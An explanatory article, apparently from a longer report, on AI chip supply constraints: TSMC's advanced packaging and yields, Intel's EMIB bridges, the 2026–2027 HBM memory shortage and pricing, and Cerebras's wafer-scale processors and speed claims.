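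TSMC has cut the time it takes to bring its stacked SoIC chips into mass production by up to 75%, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2 nm'de gaza basıyor*. This is one of the few speed gains TSMC has reported for its own factories. The article attributes the cut to advances in stacking technology, so it is unclear how much AI spending contributed.

Optical links are the other addition to the package. Accelerators in different racks exchange data through optical fibre. The parts that turn electrical signals into light normally sit in plug-in modules on the circuit board, so the signals must first cross the board, which uses energy and adds delay. Co-packaged optics puts those parts inside the package. TSMC says its version, due to begin production in 2026, is twice as power-efficient as a plug-in module and has a tenth of the delay.

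### Small tested dies and assembly losses

Even if a machine could print the 2028 package as a single die, almost none of those dies would work. The package's ten compute dies of 8 cm² total 80 cm². By the simple yield formula, Y = exp(−A × D), a single die of that size would have a yield of exp(−8), or about one in 3,000, at a defect density of 0.1 per cm². If the fab makes ten separate dies and tests them before assembly, 45% of the silicon is usable. With eighty dies of 1 cm², 90% is usable.

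Assembly failures then offset some of the gain. If each piece joins correctly with probability p and one bad joint ruins the package, a package of n pieces works with probability pⁿ. The table applies this formula to the 2028 package, with 20 HBM stacks in both designs.

| Compute dies | Pieces, including HBM | Good logic silicon | Working packages, p = 99.9% | Working packages, p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
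| 10 of 8 cm² | 30 | 45% | 97% | 74% |
| 80 of 1 cm² | 100 | 90% | 90% | 37% |

At p = 99.9%, small dies are much better because about 82% of their logic silicon ends up in a working product, compared with 44% for the large dies. At p = 99%, the figure is 33% for both designs, but 63% of the small-die packages are also ruined, each with 20 good memory stacks inside. HBM is the most expensive component of an accelerator, so a manufacturer would then choose the larger dies.

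Real assembly lines are closer to the better case. TSMC reports a yield of more than 98% for packages of 5.5 reticles. If such a package contains 14 pieces (12 HBM stacks and two compute dies), a 98% yield means that each piece joins correctly about 99.86% of the time. At that rate, a package of 30 pieces would have a yield of about 96%.

That is probably optimistic for 2028, because larger packages are harder to keep flat. Silicon and organic materials expand by different amounts when heated, so the package bends and some of the bumps lose contact. DonanımHaber's *Intel, TSMC'nin en büyük kozuna rakip oluyor* relays claims that TSMC has this problem with the four-die version of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, where the base bends in different directions. New methods also start with lower yields, as CoWoS-L did compared with CoWoS-S. A change to one of the masks fixed the main problem with CoWoS-L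 by late 2024, and its yields improved further in 2025, but Epoch AI still assumes they are below those of CoWoS-S.

### Intel's bridges

Intel's rival method, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), has been in volume production since 2017. It replaces the interposer with small slivers of silicon, which Intel embeds in the substrate only under the edges where two dies meet. These bridges carry the dense wiring, and all other connections run through the ordinary substrate.

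Bridges are small and rectangular, so they waste little silicon at the round edge of a wafer. Intel claims to use about 90% of each wafer for bridges, compared with about 60% for large interposers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year*. Intel also makes the substrates on large rectangular panels, and saves an assembly step because it doesn't have to mount the dies on an interposer first.

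The disadvantage is that the substrate becomes much harder to make. The original EMIB also limited how much power the dies above the bridges could draw, because the bridges had no vertical connections and current had to take longer paths around them. The new version, EMIB-T, adds through-silicon vias to the bridges. Intel needs it for HBM4 and for very large accelerators.

Bernstein analysts estimate that EMIB costs a few hundred dollars per chip, compared with $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS on an accelerator like Rubin. The saving is small relative to the price of such chips, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Availability is a better reason to switch to EMIB while TSMC's lines are full.

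Intel has named Amazon's cloud division, Cisco and Microsoft as EMIB customers and says there are others, according to UDN's *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位*. Google may be the most important customer. James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, relays a report that Google's order is for 2028. 陳 reports that SemiAnalysis also expects Google's next TPU to use EMIB-T, with CoWoS-L as a fallback if Intel is late. MediaTek, which reportedly designs a TPU for Google, says it uses both CoWoS and EMIB-T for customers' chips, according to 张. Google has not confirmed any of this.

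On 4 December 2026 Intel announced that it had begun making its first EMIB-T product for a customer, a package about 120 mm square with more than 20 bridges. Intel said the package was nine reticles in size and that no other company was producing one that large. In October, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*, Wei said TSMC was making five-reticle packages and planned to go to nine reticles and then 14.

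The two companies measure different things, however. Intel adds up the area of the dies, while TSMC uses the area of the interposer beneath them, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). An interposer has to be larger than the dies on it, so a package that Intel counts as nine reticles holds more silicon than one that TSMC counts as nine. In TSMC's 2028 package, ten compute dies of 8 cm² and 20 HBM stacks of 1.2 cm² come to about 104 cm². That is about 12 reticles by Intel's method, roughly level on paper with Intel's own 2028 target of 12 or more.

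Intel is well behind in production. It has given no yield for the new package. Lee Seok-hee, who runs its advanced packaging, said only that substrate yields were ahead of the year-end target and that yields on mature EMIB substrates were well above 80%, according to UDN's *英特爾祭出先進封裝版摩爾定律 從9倍光罩挑戰40倍*. He said the main difficulties with much larger packages were bending, substrate shrinkage and unreliable bumps. Chang and Chao mention a reported EMIB-T yield of about 90%, but that was in May, before Intel had started on a customer's product.

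The other uncertainty is how much EMIB-T capacity Intel will have. Intel plans to increase EMIB-T output in 2027, and will spend about $2.7 billion over two years on equipment and automation for its new packaging plant in Penang, Malaysia. A TecnoAndroid article cites Taiwanese estimates that EMIB-T capacity in 2028 will be equivalent to 40,000 to 45,000 CoWoS wafers a month, about a sixth of the article's figure for TSMC. When asked in October, Wei said TSMC would help customers who had chosen EMIB-T and then couldn't get enough of it.

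### Whether a bigger package is a better chip

TSMC says that a high-end package in 2029 could hold 48 times as many compute transistors as one from 2024. According to Tom's Hardware, the 2029 package has 24 compute dies on A14, while the 2024 package has two on N7. The increase therefore comes from having 12 times as many dies, each with about four times the transistor density. Only the factor of four comes from better transistors, and it overstates the improvement since 2024, because N7 was already old by then and Nvidia was using a version of N5.

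Most of the increase is therefore extra silicon, which the customer has to buy, power and cool. The table separates the two kinds of gain. The energy figures for EMIB come from Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps*.

| Change | Extra silicon or area | Gain in density, speed or energy |
|---|---|---|
| From 5.5 to 14 reticles | About 2.5 times the area | None in the silicon itself, but more data stays inside the package |
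| From N7 to A14 dies | None | About 4 times the transistors per unit of area |
| A second die on top of the first | Up to twice the silicon on the same footprint | Much shorter connections between the two |
| From the first EMIB to EMIB-T | None | Energy per bit between dies falls from 500 to 250 femtojoules |
| Optics inside the package | None | Half the energy and a tenth of the delay of a plug-in module |

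Suppose two dies exchange 10 terabytes a second. At 250 femtojoules per bit, this takes about 20 watts, compared with 40 watts using the first version of EMIB. Dayo and colleagues give a figure of 10,000 femtojoules per bit for ordinary memory across a circuit board. At that rate, the same traffic would take 800 watts, though the memory chips themselves use some of that. Moving data inside the package instead of across the board can therefore save a great deal of energy. Halving the energy used by links within the package saves only about 20 watts in this example, which is little on an accelerator that uses a couple of kilowatts.

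A larger package also improves speed by reducing communication delays, which transistor counts don't measure. A large language model does not fit on one accelerator, so companies spread it over many, which spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. With more dies and memory in each package, less of that data has to travel over the slower links between packages. How much this helps depends on the model and the software.

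A data centre with a fixed electricity supply benefits far less than the 48-fold claim suggests, because adding more of the same kind of silicon increases power use proportionally.

The case that AI spending sped up the technology is stronger for packaging than for TSMC's nodes. The basic packaging methods predate the AI boom, but TSMC's earlier plans stopped at 9.5 reticles in 2027, and it only recently added a 14-reticle package for 2028. Few customers outside AI need ten large compute dies in one package, so without AI demand TSMC would have had little reason to develop the larger package by 2028.

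## High-bandwidth memory: the shortage AI created

TSMC eased the packaging shortage of early 2025 by adding packaging lines, but every accelerator it packages also needs HBM, and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron could not expand as quickly. In September 2026 Micron's president, Manish Bhatia, called memory the main constraint on AI, ahead of logic chips and electricity, according to The Business Times' *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* (2026). C.C. Wei had made a similar claim about TSMC's wafers in January, and both men were talking about their own company's product. Prices better support Bhatia's claim, since ordinary memory has become several times more expensive in a year, while TSMC's average wafer price has risen by about 20% a year.

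### Why memory limits speed

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the accelerator works through the model's weights, the billions of numbers the model learned in training. They don't fit on the processor die, so the accelerator has to read them from HBM again for every token. This limits the speed that any one user can get:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

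A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 GB. The memory on Nvidia's H100, the leading accelerator of 2023, supplies 3.35 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes 70 / 3,350 seconds, or about 0.021. The chip can therefore generate at most 48 tokens a second, even with ten times as many arithmetic units. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, assumes that an H100 achieves about half its peak bandwidth in practice, which would lower the limit to about 24 tokens a second. The table uses the peak bandwidths from his paper.

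| Accelerator | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Limit for a 70 GB model (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 48 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 69 |
| B200 | 8 | 114 |
| Rubin | 16 | 229 |

Serving many users at once raises a chip's total output because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them, but each user still waits for the whole pass. Along with the weights, the chip reads each conversation's KV cache, a store of intermediate results that grows as the conversation gets longer.

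Software can get round part of the bandwidth limit. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, has 744 billion weights but uses 40 billion for each token. At one byte per weight, the H100's bandwidth would allow about 84 tokens a second. All the weights still have to fit in memory, so the amount of memory can matter as much as its speed. Matsuoka calculates that holding GLM-5.2 takes roughly ten H100s, or three of the newer GB300s with 288 GB each.

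### How a stack is built

HBM is made by stacking DRAM dies. The manufacturer makes thousands of vertical copper connections through each die, grinds it to a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, and stacks eight or twelve dies with tiny bumps between them. A base die at the bottom passes signals between the stack and the processor. The short vertical paths make it possible for HBM4 to have 2,048 data lines, compared with 64 in a DDR5 module, the ordinary memory in a server or PC.

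HBM's vertical connections and wide-interface circuits take up space that could have held memory cells. Stacking also causes assembly losses like those in advanced packaging. If each of 12 layers bonds correctly 99% of the time, 11% of stacks fail, and each failure wastes up to a dozen good dies. HBM therefore takes three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026).

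The ratio may get worse. Kim Jae-june, who runs memory sales at Samsung, said in October that the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, would have larger dies and many more metal layers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung's record $80.4B Q3 profit fails to impress investors* (2026). TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) argues that packaging also increasingly limits HBM's progress, and that further gains will depend on methods such as hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper and which TSMC already uses in SoIC.

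HBM4 also changed how the base die is made. Memory makers used to build it on their own DRAM processes, but SK hynix now has TSMC make it on a logic process, and Samsung uses its own 4 nm foundry line. Logic transistors switch faster and use less power, which helps because the base die has to drive twice as many lines as before. They also leave room for extra circuits, such as a memory controller that would otherwise take up space on the accelerator. Memory makers plan to sell customised base dies starting with HBM4E, and the orders AMD and Nvidia have reportedly placed at Samsung's second Taylor fab may be an early sign of this.

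The disadvantage is that HBM now needs foundry capacity as well as DRAM capacity. Samsung says its 4 nm base die has reached the best yield its foundry has ever had this early in mass production, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. A base die measures about 1.2 cm², so the yield is weak evidence of how well Samsung could make an accelerator.

### First more memory, then higher prices

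HBM was already the most expensive part of an accelerator in early 2024, when it made up 52% of component costs at Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that its share had reached 63% by late 2025. The four companies' component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of that increase, implying that HBM spending rose from about $12 billion to $32 billion. If errors in the cost estimates all pushed HBM's share the same way, the late-2025 figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%, so the rise is more certain than its exact size.

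Much of that increase paid for more memory per chip. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB of HBM, twice as much as the H200. The next increase will come mostly from prices. ITHome's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026) gives TrendForce's November forecast that HBM4 will go from $2.05 per gigabit in 2026 to between $3 and $5.50 in 2027. TrendForce expects the average price for all HBM to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, according to Sean. A Rubin GPU has about 300 GB of HBM, or 2,400 gigabits, so at the forecast HBM4 prices its memory would go from costing about $4,900 to between $7,200 and $13,200.

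These figures are forecasts because suppliers keep contract prices secret. Samsung has reportedly asked for a price in the mid-to-high $4 range for 2027, compared with about $1.50 for HBM3E, according to The Tribune's *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026). In August, UBS still expected an average rise of only 79%, according to TrendForce (2026).

The main reason for the rise is that HBM had become cheap compared with ordinary memory. HBM3E once cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, according to TrendForce (2025). Then cloud companies began buying ordinary memory for their AI servers too. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026). That is $3 a gigabit, nearly twice the average price of HBM. HBM's price could not keep up because suppliers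 set it once a year. DRAMeXchange (2026) reports that by the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of server DDR5 brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM.

TechRadar gives an average DRAM price of $1.90 per gigabit. If HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabit, it would have to cost about $6 to $8 per gigabit to earn the same revenue from each wafer. Even the doubled price forecast for 2027 is lower than that. Accelerator buyers and server buyers, often the same cloud companies, are now bidding against each other for the same wafers.

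Of the three HBM manufacturers, Samsung says it has sold all its supply for 2027, and Micron says it has sold most of its own. SK hynix went further in October, saying its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). However, signed contracts cover only a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the rest of the claim depends on orders still under discussion.

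SK hynix also said that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (Dong, 2026). Like those of TSMC's customers, these requests probably overstate the shortage.

### Phones and PCs

DRAM makers can use much of the same equipment for HBM and ordinary memory. TrendForce expects HBM's share of the three companies' DRAM wafers to rise from 23% in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027. If HBM takes 3.5 times as many wafers per bit as ordinary memory and total wafer output stays the same, this shift would produce 30% more HBM but 9% less ordinary memory, and 6% fewer bits overall. Because output is growing, the shift instead slows the growth of ordinary memory. UDN's *2027科技產業大預測／DRAM 供給緊張延續 產品開發傾向高頻寬方案* reports TrendForce's forecast that total DRAM supply, measured in bits, will grow by 24% in 2027.

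DRAM revenue has grown mostly because prices have risen, not because more memory has been shipped. TechRadar reports a Counterpoint Research estimate that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, at nearly $200 billion, while shipments rose by only about 4%. The 4% is probably a change from the previous quarter, since a forecast that growth will slow to 24% in 2027 implies faster growth in 2026. Even if shipments grew by a quarter over the year, prices must have nearly quadrupled to produce that revenue.

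Consumer electronics companies have the most trouble paying these prices. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%, according to TechRadar. Samsung both benefits and suffers from the shortage. Its chip division earned 106.5 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter, while its phone, television and appliance division made a loss for the second quarter in a row, partly because of memory prices. Samsung expects the smartphone market to shrink again in 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망*.

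Relief in 2027 looks unlikely, although price rises are slowing. According to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026), TrendForce estimates that ordinary DRAM contract prices will rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter. The increase is limited partly because long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of all purchases and partly because PC and phone makers can hardly pay more.

Cloud companies are also paying more for memory. Memory and flash storage will take 47% of their capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026). The 2027 figure is hard to believe because Alphabet spends about 65% of its infrastructure budget on all its servers and networking equipment, including processors. Memory alone could hardly take 68% unless that budget changed a great deal. Even the 2026 figure would mean that much of the record spending buys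 the same memory at a higher price.

### Factories, deposits and the last glut

Memory makers have good reason to be careful about building new fabs. One company's DDR5 can usually replace another's, so prices collapse for everyone when supply exceeds demand. A fab takes years to build, so companies that invest during the same boom tend to open their fabs together after it ends. Prices peaked in 2018 and crashed in 2019, then rose during the pandemic and crashed again starting in 2022. In 2023 SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won, and Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won.

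That slump helped cause the current shortage. SK hynix had decided to cut its 2023 investment by more than half, and demand for accelerators took off that same year. AI demand would have strained supply in any case, but if companies had started more fabs in 2023, those fabs would be opening around now.

The three companies have since raised their budgets sharply. Samsung plans capital spending of 84.4 trillion won in 2026, up 31.7 trillion won from 2025, and 76.8 trillion won of the total is for chips of all kinds. Micron spent $27.4 billion in its fiscal year to early September and expects to spend about $25 billion in the following six months, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). The dates of the main new plants show when this spending will produce memory, and those for Micron come from Bhagat's *Micron's Higher FY27 CapEx* (2026).

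| Plant | Opening or expansion |
|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, South Korea | Opened in late 2025, full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| Micron HBM packaging, Singapore | Early 2027 |
| Micron ID1, Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| SK hynix Yongin, first phase, South Korea | Full operation in 2027 |
| Micron ID2, Idaho | Late 2028 |

SK hynix's M15X fab opened ahead of schedule, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). Money can therefore bring a memory fab forward a little, as it did with TSMC's second Arizona fab, but larger increases in output take longer. Most of the rise in Micron's budget pays for clean rooms that will be ready in late 2028 or after, and Kim told investors that extra investment in 2027 could hardly add to Samsung's output in 2028. He blamed construction times, rising tool prices and longer waits for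 tools.

Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and EUV machines to speed up expansion, according to Epoch AI. But SK hynix has little need for the money and has decided not to build much faster. It had 114.5 trillion won, about $86 billion, in cash at the end of September, and its operating margin in the third quarter was 80%, according to SK hynix (2026). It plans to pay shareholders about 100 trillion won for 2026, roughly twice its capital spending for the year, which Bhagat puts in the high 40 trillions of won.

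Manufacturers want their customers to help protect them from the next slump. Micron's customers have made financial commitments of $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits, under long-term agreements that should bring in about $150 billion. SK hynix has contracts with 14 customers, typically for five years, that set a price range and require deposits. These contracts would soften a slump but not prevent one. The $32 billion covers about a fifth of Micron's promised revenue, so a customer that faced bankruptcy or found a much cheaper supplier might still try to get out.

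SK hynix is therefore building the shells of new fabs early, but will open their clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires, according to Kwon and Park (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. This is a sensible compromise, since shells take a long time to build and having them ready lets the company add capacity sooner. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Matsuoka is less sure and models two cases, one in which HBM prices return to normal from 2028 and one in which they stay high until 2030. Several of the new fabs should reach full output around 2029, so a glut is quite possible then if AI spending slows.

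### New generations and thinner stacks

SK hynix reached volume production first with each recent generation, and the gaps between them have shortened somewhat.

| Generation | Volume production | Data lines | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | June 2022 | 1,024 | 0.8 TB/s |
| HBM3E | March 2024 | 1,024 | about 1.2 TB/s |
| HBM4 | Late 2025 at SK hynix, February 2026 at Samsung | 2,048 | 2 TB/s or more |
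| HBM4E | First half of 2027 at Samsung | 2,048 | Higher than HBM4 |

HBM2E went into mass production in July 2020, and HBM3 followed 23 months later. HBM3E came 21 months after HBM3, and SK hynix had its HBM4 production system ready 18 months after that. Samsung's HBM4E should arrive 11 to 16 months after its HBM4. HBM4E should take less time than HBM4 did because it is a refinement, although HBM3E was also a refinement and took longer than HBM4.

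AI demand probably explains part of HBM4's early arrival. In 2023 the industry expected HBM4 in 2026, but SK hynix began shipping it in the last quarter of 2025. In November 2024 Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK hynix's parent group, said that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had asked for HBM4 six months sooner. But SK hynix was already aiming for the second half of 2025 and shipped late in that period, so the demand seems to have brought HBM4 forward by months at most. Large volumes took longer, as SK hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E only in the fourth quarter of 2026.

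Even a few months is more than AI spending has visibly gained for TSMC's main nodes. A new HBM generation can reuse a working DRAM process and change the interface, the base die and the stacking, which takes less basic research than a new transistor. Improving the memory cell is harder. SK hynix is developing a more compact cell layout and 3D DRAM, which would build cells upwards. Micron announced $10 billion for research labs in Idaho that will look for what comes after DRAM (Lilly, 2026, *Micron To Pour $10 Billion Into US Hub*). Neither effort will ease the current shortage.

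The shortage is making some accelerators worse than their designers intended. Nvidia is reportedly considering cutting the HBM stacks on its Rubin Ultra from 12 layers to eight, according to ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). Each GPU would have a third less memory, but the same number of DRAM dies would supply 50% more GPUs. Each gigabit would cost 10–20% more because the cost of each stack's base die would be spread over fewer layers. SK hynix expects larger dies in HBM4E to make up for much of the lost capacity. Dong also mentions reports that Nvidia has lowered its bandwidth target for HBM4.

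A stack's speed depends on the number of data lines and how fast they run, so removing layers does not by itself slow it down. With 50% more GPUs and a third less memory on each, total memory stays the same and total bandwidth rises by half. A company whose models fit easily in the smaller memory would benefit, but one running a very large model would have to spread it over more GPUs, which would use up much of the gain.

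## Cerebras: a processor the size of a wafer

Cerebras, a Californian company founded in 2016, makes an accelerator that keeps the model's weights in SRAM, on the same silicon as the processor, so it needs no HBM. An ordinary die has far too little SRAM to hold the weights, so Cerebras turns each wafer into a single chip, the Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE).

*Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that TSMC prints the wafer as a grid of 84 identical dies. On a normal wafer, the narrow strips between dies hold no working circuits because a saw will cut through them. On Cerebras's Wafer-Scale Engine, wires cross those strips and connect each die to its neighbours. Cerebras trims off the round edge, leaving a 21.5 cm square (462 cm²). The square holds 900,000 active cores, small processors that each have their own share of 44 GB of SRAM. Unlike TSMC with its planned SoW-X,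 Cerebras cannot discard faulty dies before joining them.

### Building around the flaws

The simple yield formula shows why nobody had sold such a chip before. At 0.1 fatal flaws per square centimetre, a chip of 462 cm² has a yield of

Y = exp(−462 × 0.1) = exp(−46.2)

or about one in 10²⁰. Even with a tenth as many flaws, only one wafer in a hundred would be perfect. The average wafer has 46 fatal flaws, and Cerebras needs to sell it anyway.

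Cerebras limits the damage from manufacturing flaws by making the cores tiny. According to Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), each one measures about 0.05 mm², compared with roughly 6 mm² for a core on Nvidia's H100. A flaw normally disables only the core it lands on, so 46 flaws disable little more than 2 mm² of silicon. The wafer has 970,000 cores, 70,000 more than the product uses. When tests find a dead core, spare connections carry data around it and a nearby core takes over its work. Memory makers have long repaired their chips in a similar way, according to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*.

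Some of the rerouting is physical. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras orders a custom set of masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch of wafers, to route around the faulty cores. The masks add a good deal to the roughly $20,000 that TSMC charges for an N5 wafer, but with them nearly every wafer becomes a working product.

Cerebras calculates that a wafer of H100-sized dies loses 164 times as much silicon to flaws as its own wafer does. Customers get much less benefit, because both companies switch off far more cores than random flaws require. Cerebras enables 93% of its cores, and Nvidia enables 92% of the H100's. The spares probably also cover clusters of flaws and cores that work too slowly. Small cores make a wafer-sized chip possible, but the chip uses only 65% of the wafer's area, while 72 H100 dies cover 83%.

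### Power, heat and stress

The wafer in the CS-3, the system Cerebras sold until this year, draws about 25 kilowatts at around 1 volt, or roughly 25,000 amperes. The current comes from 84 power modules on the far side of the circuit board, one behind each die, and takes a short path through the board. Bringing it in from the edges would waste a lot of power in the wiring.

All of this power turns into heat, about 50 watts per square centimetre on average and more in the hottest places. About 100 litres of water a minute flow through fine channels in a copper plate pressed against the wafer. The water has to arrive at about 21°C. Nvidia's Blackwell racks can use water at up to 45°C, which many sites can supply without refrigeration for much of the year. Cerebras's data centre in Oklahoma City needs a large chiller plant, which uses some of the energy that the design saves by moving data shorter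 distances.

Silicon also expands less than a circuit board when heated. With typical materials, a 50°C rise would make the board grow about a tenth of a millimetre more than the wafer across its width, and a mismatch like this can crack a conventional package. Cerebras puts a flexible connector between the wafer and the board, and polishes the copper plate so it can slide against the wafer without losing contact.

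### Huge bandwidth, little memory

The current system, the CS-4, is a rack with three wafers. Cerebras (2026) announced it in August, with first shipments due in the third quarter. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) describes the wafer, the WSE-3 Turbo, as the existing 5 nm chip with twice the power and a higher clock speed, at about the same cost. The table compares it with Nvidia's Rubin.

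| | WSE-3 Turbo | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Processor silicon | 462 cm² | about 16 cm² |
| Main memory | 44 GB of SRAM | about 300 GB of HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 43,200 TB/s | 16 TB/s |
| Time to read all of it once | 1 microsecond | 19,000 microseconds |

A Cerebras wafer contains as much processor silicon as 29 Rubin GPUs. It has about 90 times the memory bandwidth of those GPUs combined, but one two-hundredth of their memory.

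The wafer's arithmetic is less impressive than its bandwidth. Cerebras advertises 250 petaflops (250 quadrillion operations a second) for the Turbo, and advertised 125 for the previous version. Xie and colleagues found that the 125 figure assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight calculations because they involve a zero. Without that assumption, the older wafer reaches 15.6 petaflops, and the same correction would give the Turbo about 31. One Rubin GPU reaches 35, although it uses 4-bit numbers and the wafer uses 16-bit ones.

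### Models that do not fit

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight. Cerebras splits the model's layers, its successive stages of calculation, across four wafers. The first wafer works through the first quarter of the layers and passes its results to the second, and so on, while the weights stay in place.

The weights have to stay on the wafers because the connections between wafers are slow. A CS-3 wafer can send or receive only 150 GB a second, a sixth of what a Blackwell GPU can exchange with its neighbours. Bringing in 140 GB of weights from outside would take almost a second for every token. The results passed from one wafer to the next are only about 16 kilobytes per token and take a tenth of a microsecond to send. The link's fixed delay is longer, at about 5 microseconds on the CS-3 and as little as 2 on the CS-4.

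Faster links are difficult to add because all 84 exposures have to be identical for the wires between dies to line up. Any circuits for outside connections would therefore appear in every die, and most of them would be useless because they would be in the middle of the wafer. The CS-4 doubles the link speed to 300 GB a second, which is still a third of Blackwell's.

Splitting a model across four wafers also increases the memory needed for KV caches. Only one wafer works on a given request at a time, so Cerebras has to keep at least four groups of requests moving through the system to avoid leaving wafers idle. Each group has its own KV cache, which takes up SRAM that could hold weights. Larger models need more wafers and therefore more groups of requests, whereas the wafer's special advantage is serving a few users very quickly.

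Xie and colleagues estimate that serving long conversations with DeepSeek V4, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, would take 24 CS-3 systems, which together have about 1 TB of SRAM. For the same money, a customer could buy five racks of Nvidia's GB300, with 100 TB of HBM in total. The racks would be much slower for each user but could serve far more people.

Long conversations add to the problem. In May, Cerebras's public service accepted at most 128,000 tokens per request. In a sample of about 432,000 requests from AI coding tools, Xie and colleagues found a median length of 96,000 tokens, and a large share of the requests exceeded Cerebras's limit.

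Cerebras says the CS-4 can support models with more than 50 trillion weights. At one byte each, 50 trillion weights would fill about 1,140 wafers. Each token would take 2.3 milliseconds to pass through all of them at 2 microseconds a step, so each user would get at most about 440 tokens a second without speculative decoding. That is still fast, but a single copy of the model would use almost 400 racks.

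One partial solution is to give Cerebras's wafers only the work that suits them, which is writing the answer. A system writes an answer one token at a time, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth and little arithmetic. It can process all the tokens of a user's prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic and little memory bandwidth, so other chips can handle that step. Cerebras now uses AMD's graphics processors for prompts in its own cloud, and plans to pair its wafers with Amazon's Trainium chips in Amazon's data centres.

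In May, the largest model in full production on Cerebras's public service had 120 billion weights, so Xie and colleagues concluded that Cerebras could serve only fairly small models economically. Three months later, OpenAI previewed a faster version of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models, that runs on Cerebras hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). In November, however, Cerebras still lacked the capacity for a broad release, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026). Large models can evidently run on Cerebras's wafers, but they need many of them.

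### How fast, and at what price

The most useful speed figures come from the share prospectus Cerebras (2026) published in May. They show how fast a single user receives output after sending a 10,000-token prompt, as of 14 April 2026. Cerebras measured its own speed, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis supplied the figures for four large cloud services for each model.

| Model | Cerebras (tokens/s) | Four cloud services (tokens/s) |
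|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,457 | 62–164 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,735 | 241–458 |

Cerebras's claim to be "up to 15 times" faster matches its lead over the quickest of the four services in the first row. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the lead is less than fourfold. The first row also matters less to customers because Cerebras was retiring its Llama 70B service by May.

Cerebras's 15-fold lead in speed is much smaller than its 2,625-fold lead in memory bandwidth over Nvidia's B200. Dividing bandwidth by the bytes read per token gives a maximum of 150,000 tokens a second for Llama 70B on CS-3 wafers. They reach less than 2% of that, so bandwidth is no longer the limit. The time probably goes to arithmetic, moving results between cores, and serving other users' requests. The speed lead is also smaller because GPU services exceed the limit of 57 tokens a second for a single B200,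 mainly by spreading the model over several GPUs.

Results depend heavily on test conditions. In August 2025 Cerebras advertised 3,000 tokens a second for GPT-OSS-120B on the CS-3, about 70% more than it measured the following April, perhaps because the earlier test used shorter prompts or had fewer users. Cerebras claims that the CS-4 produces more than 4,400 tokens a second, "up to 30 times faster" than GPUs. That implies a GPU speed of about 150 tokens a second, well below the speeds of all four cloud services in the April test. The CS-4 would be about ten times faster than the quickest of them.

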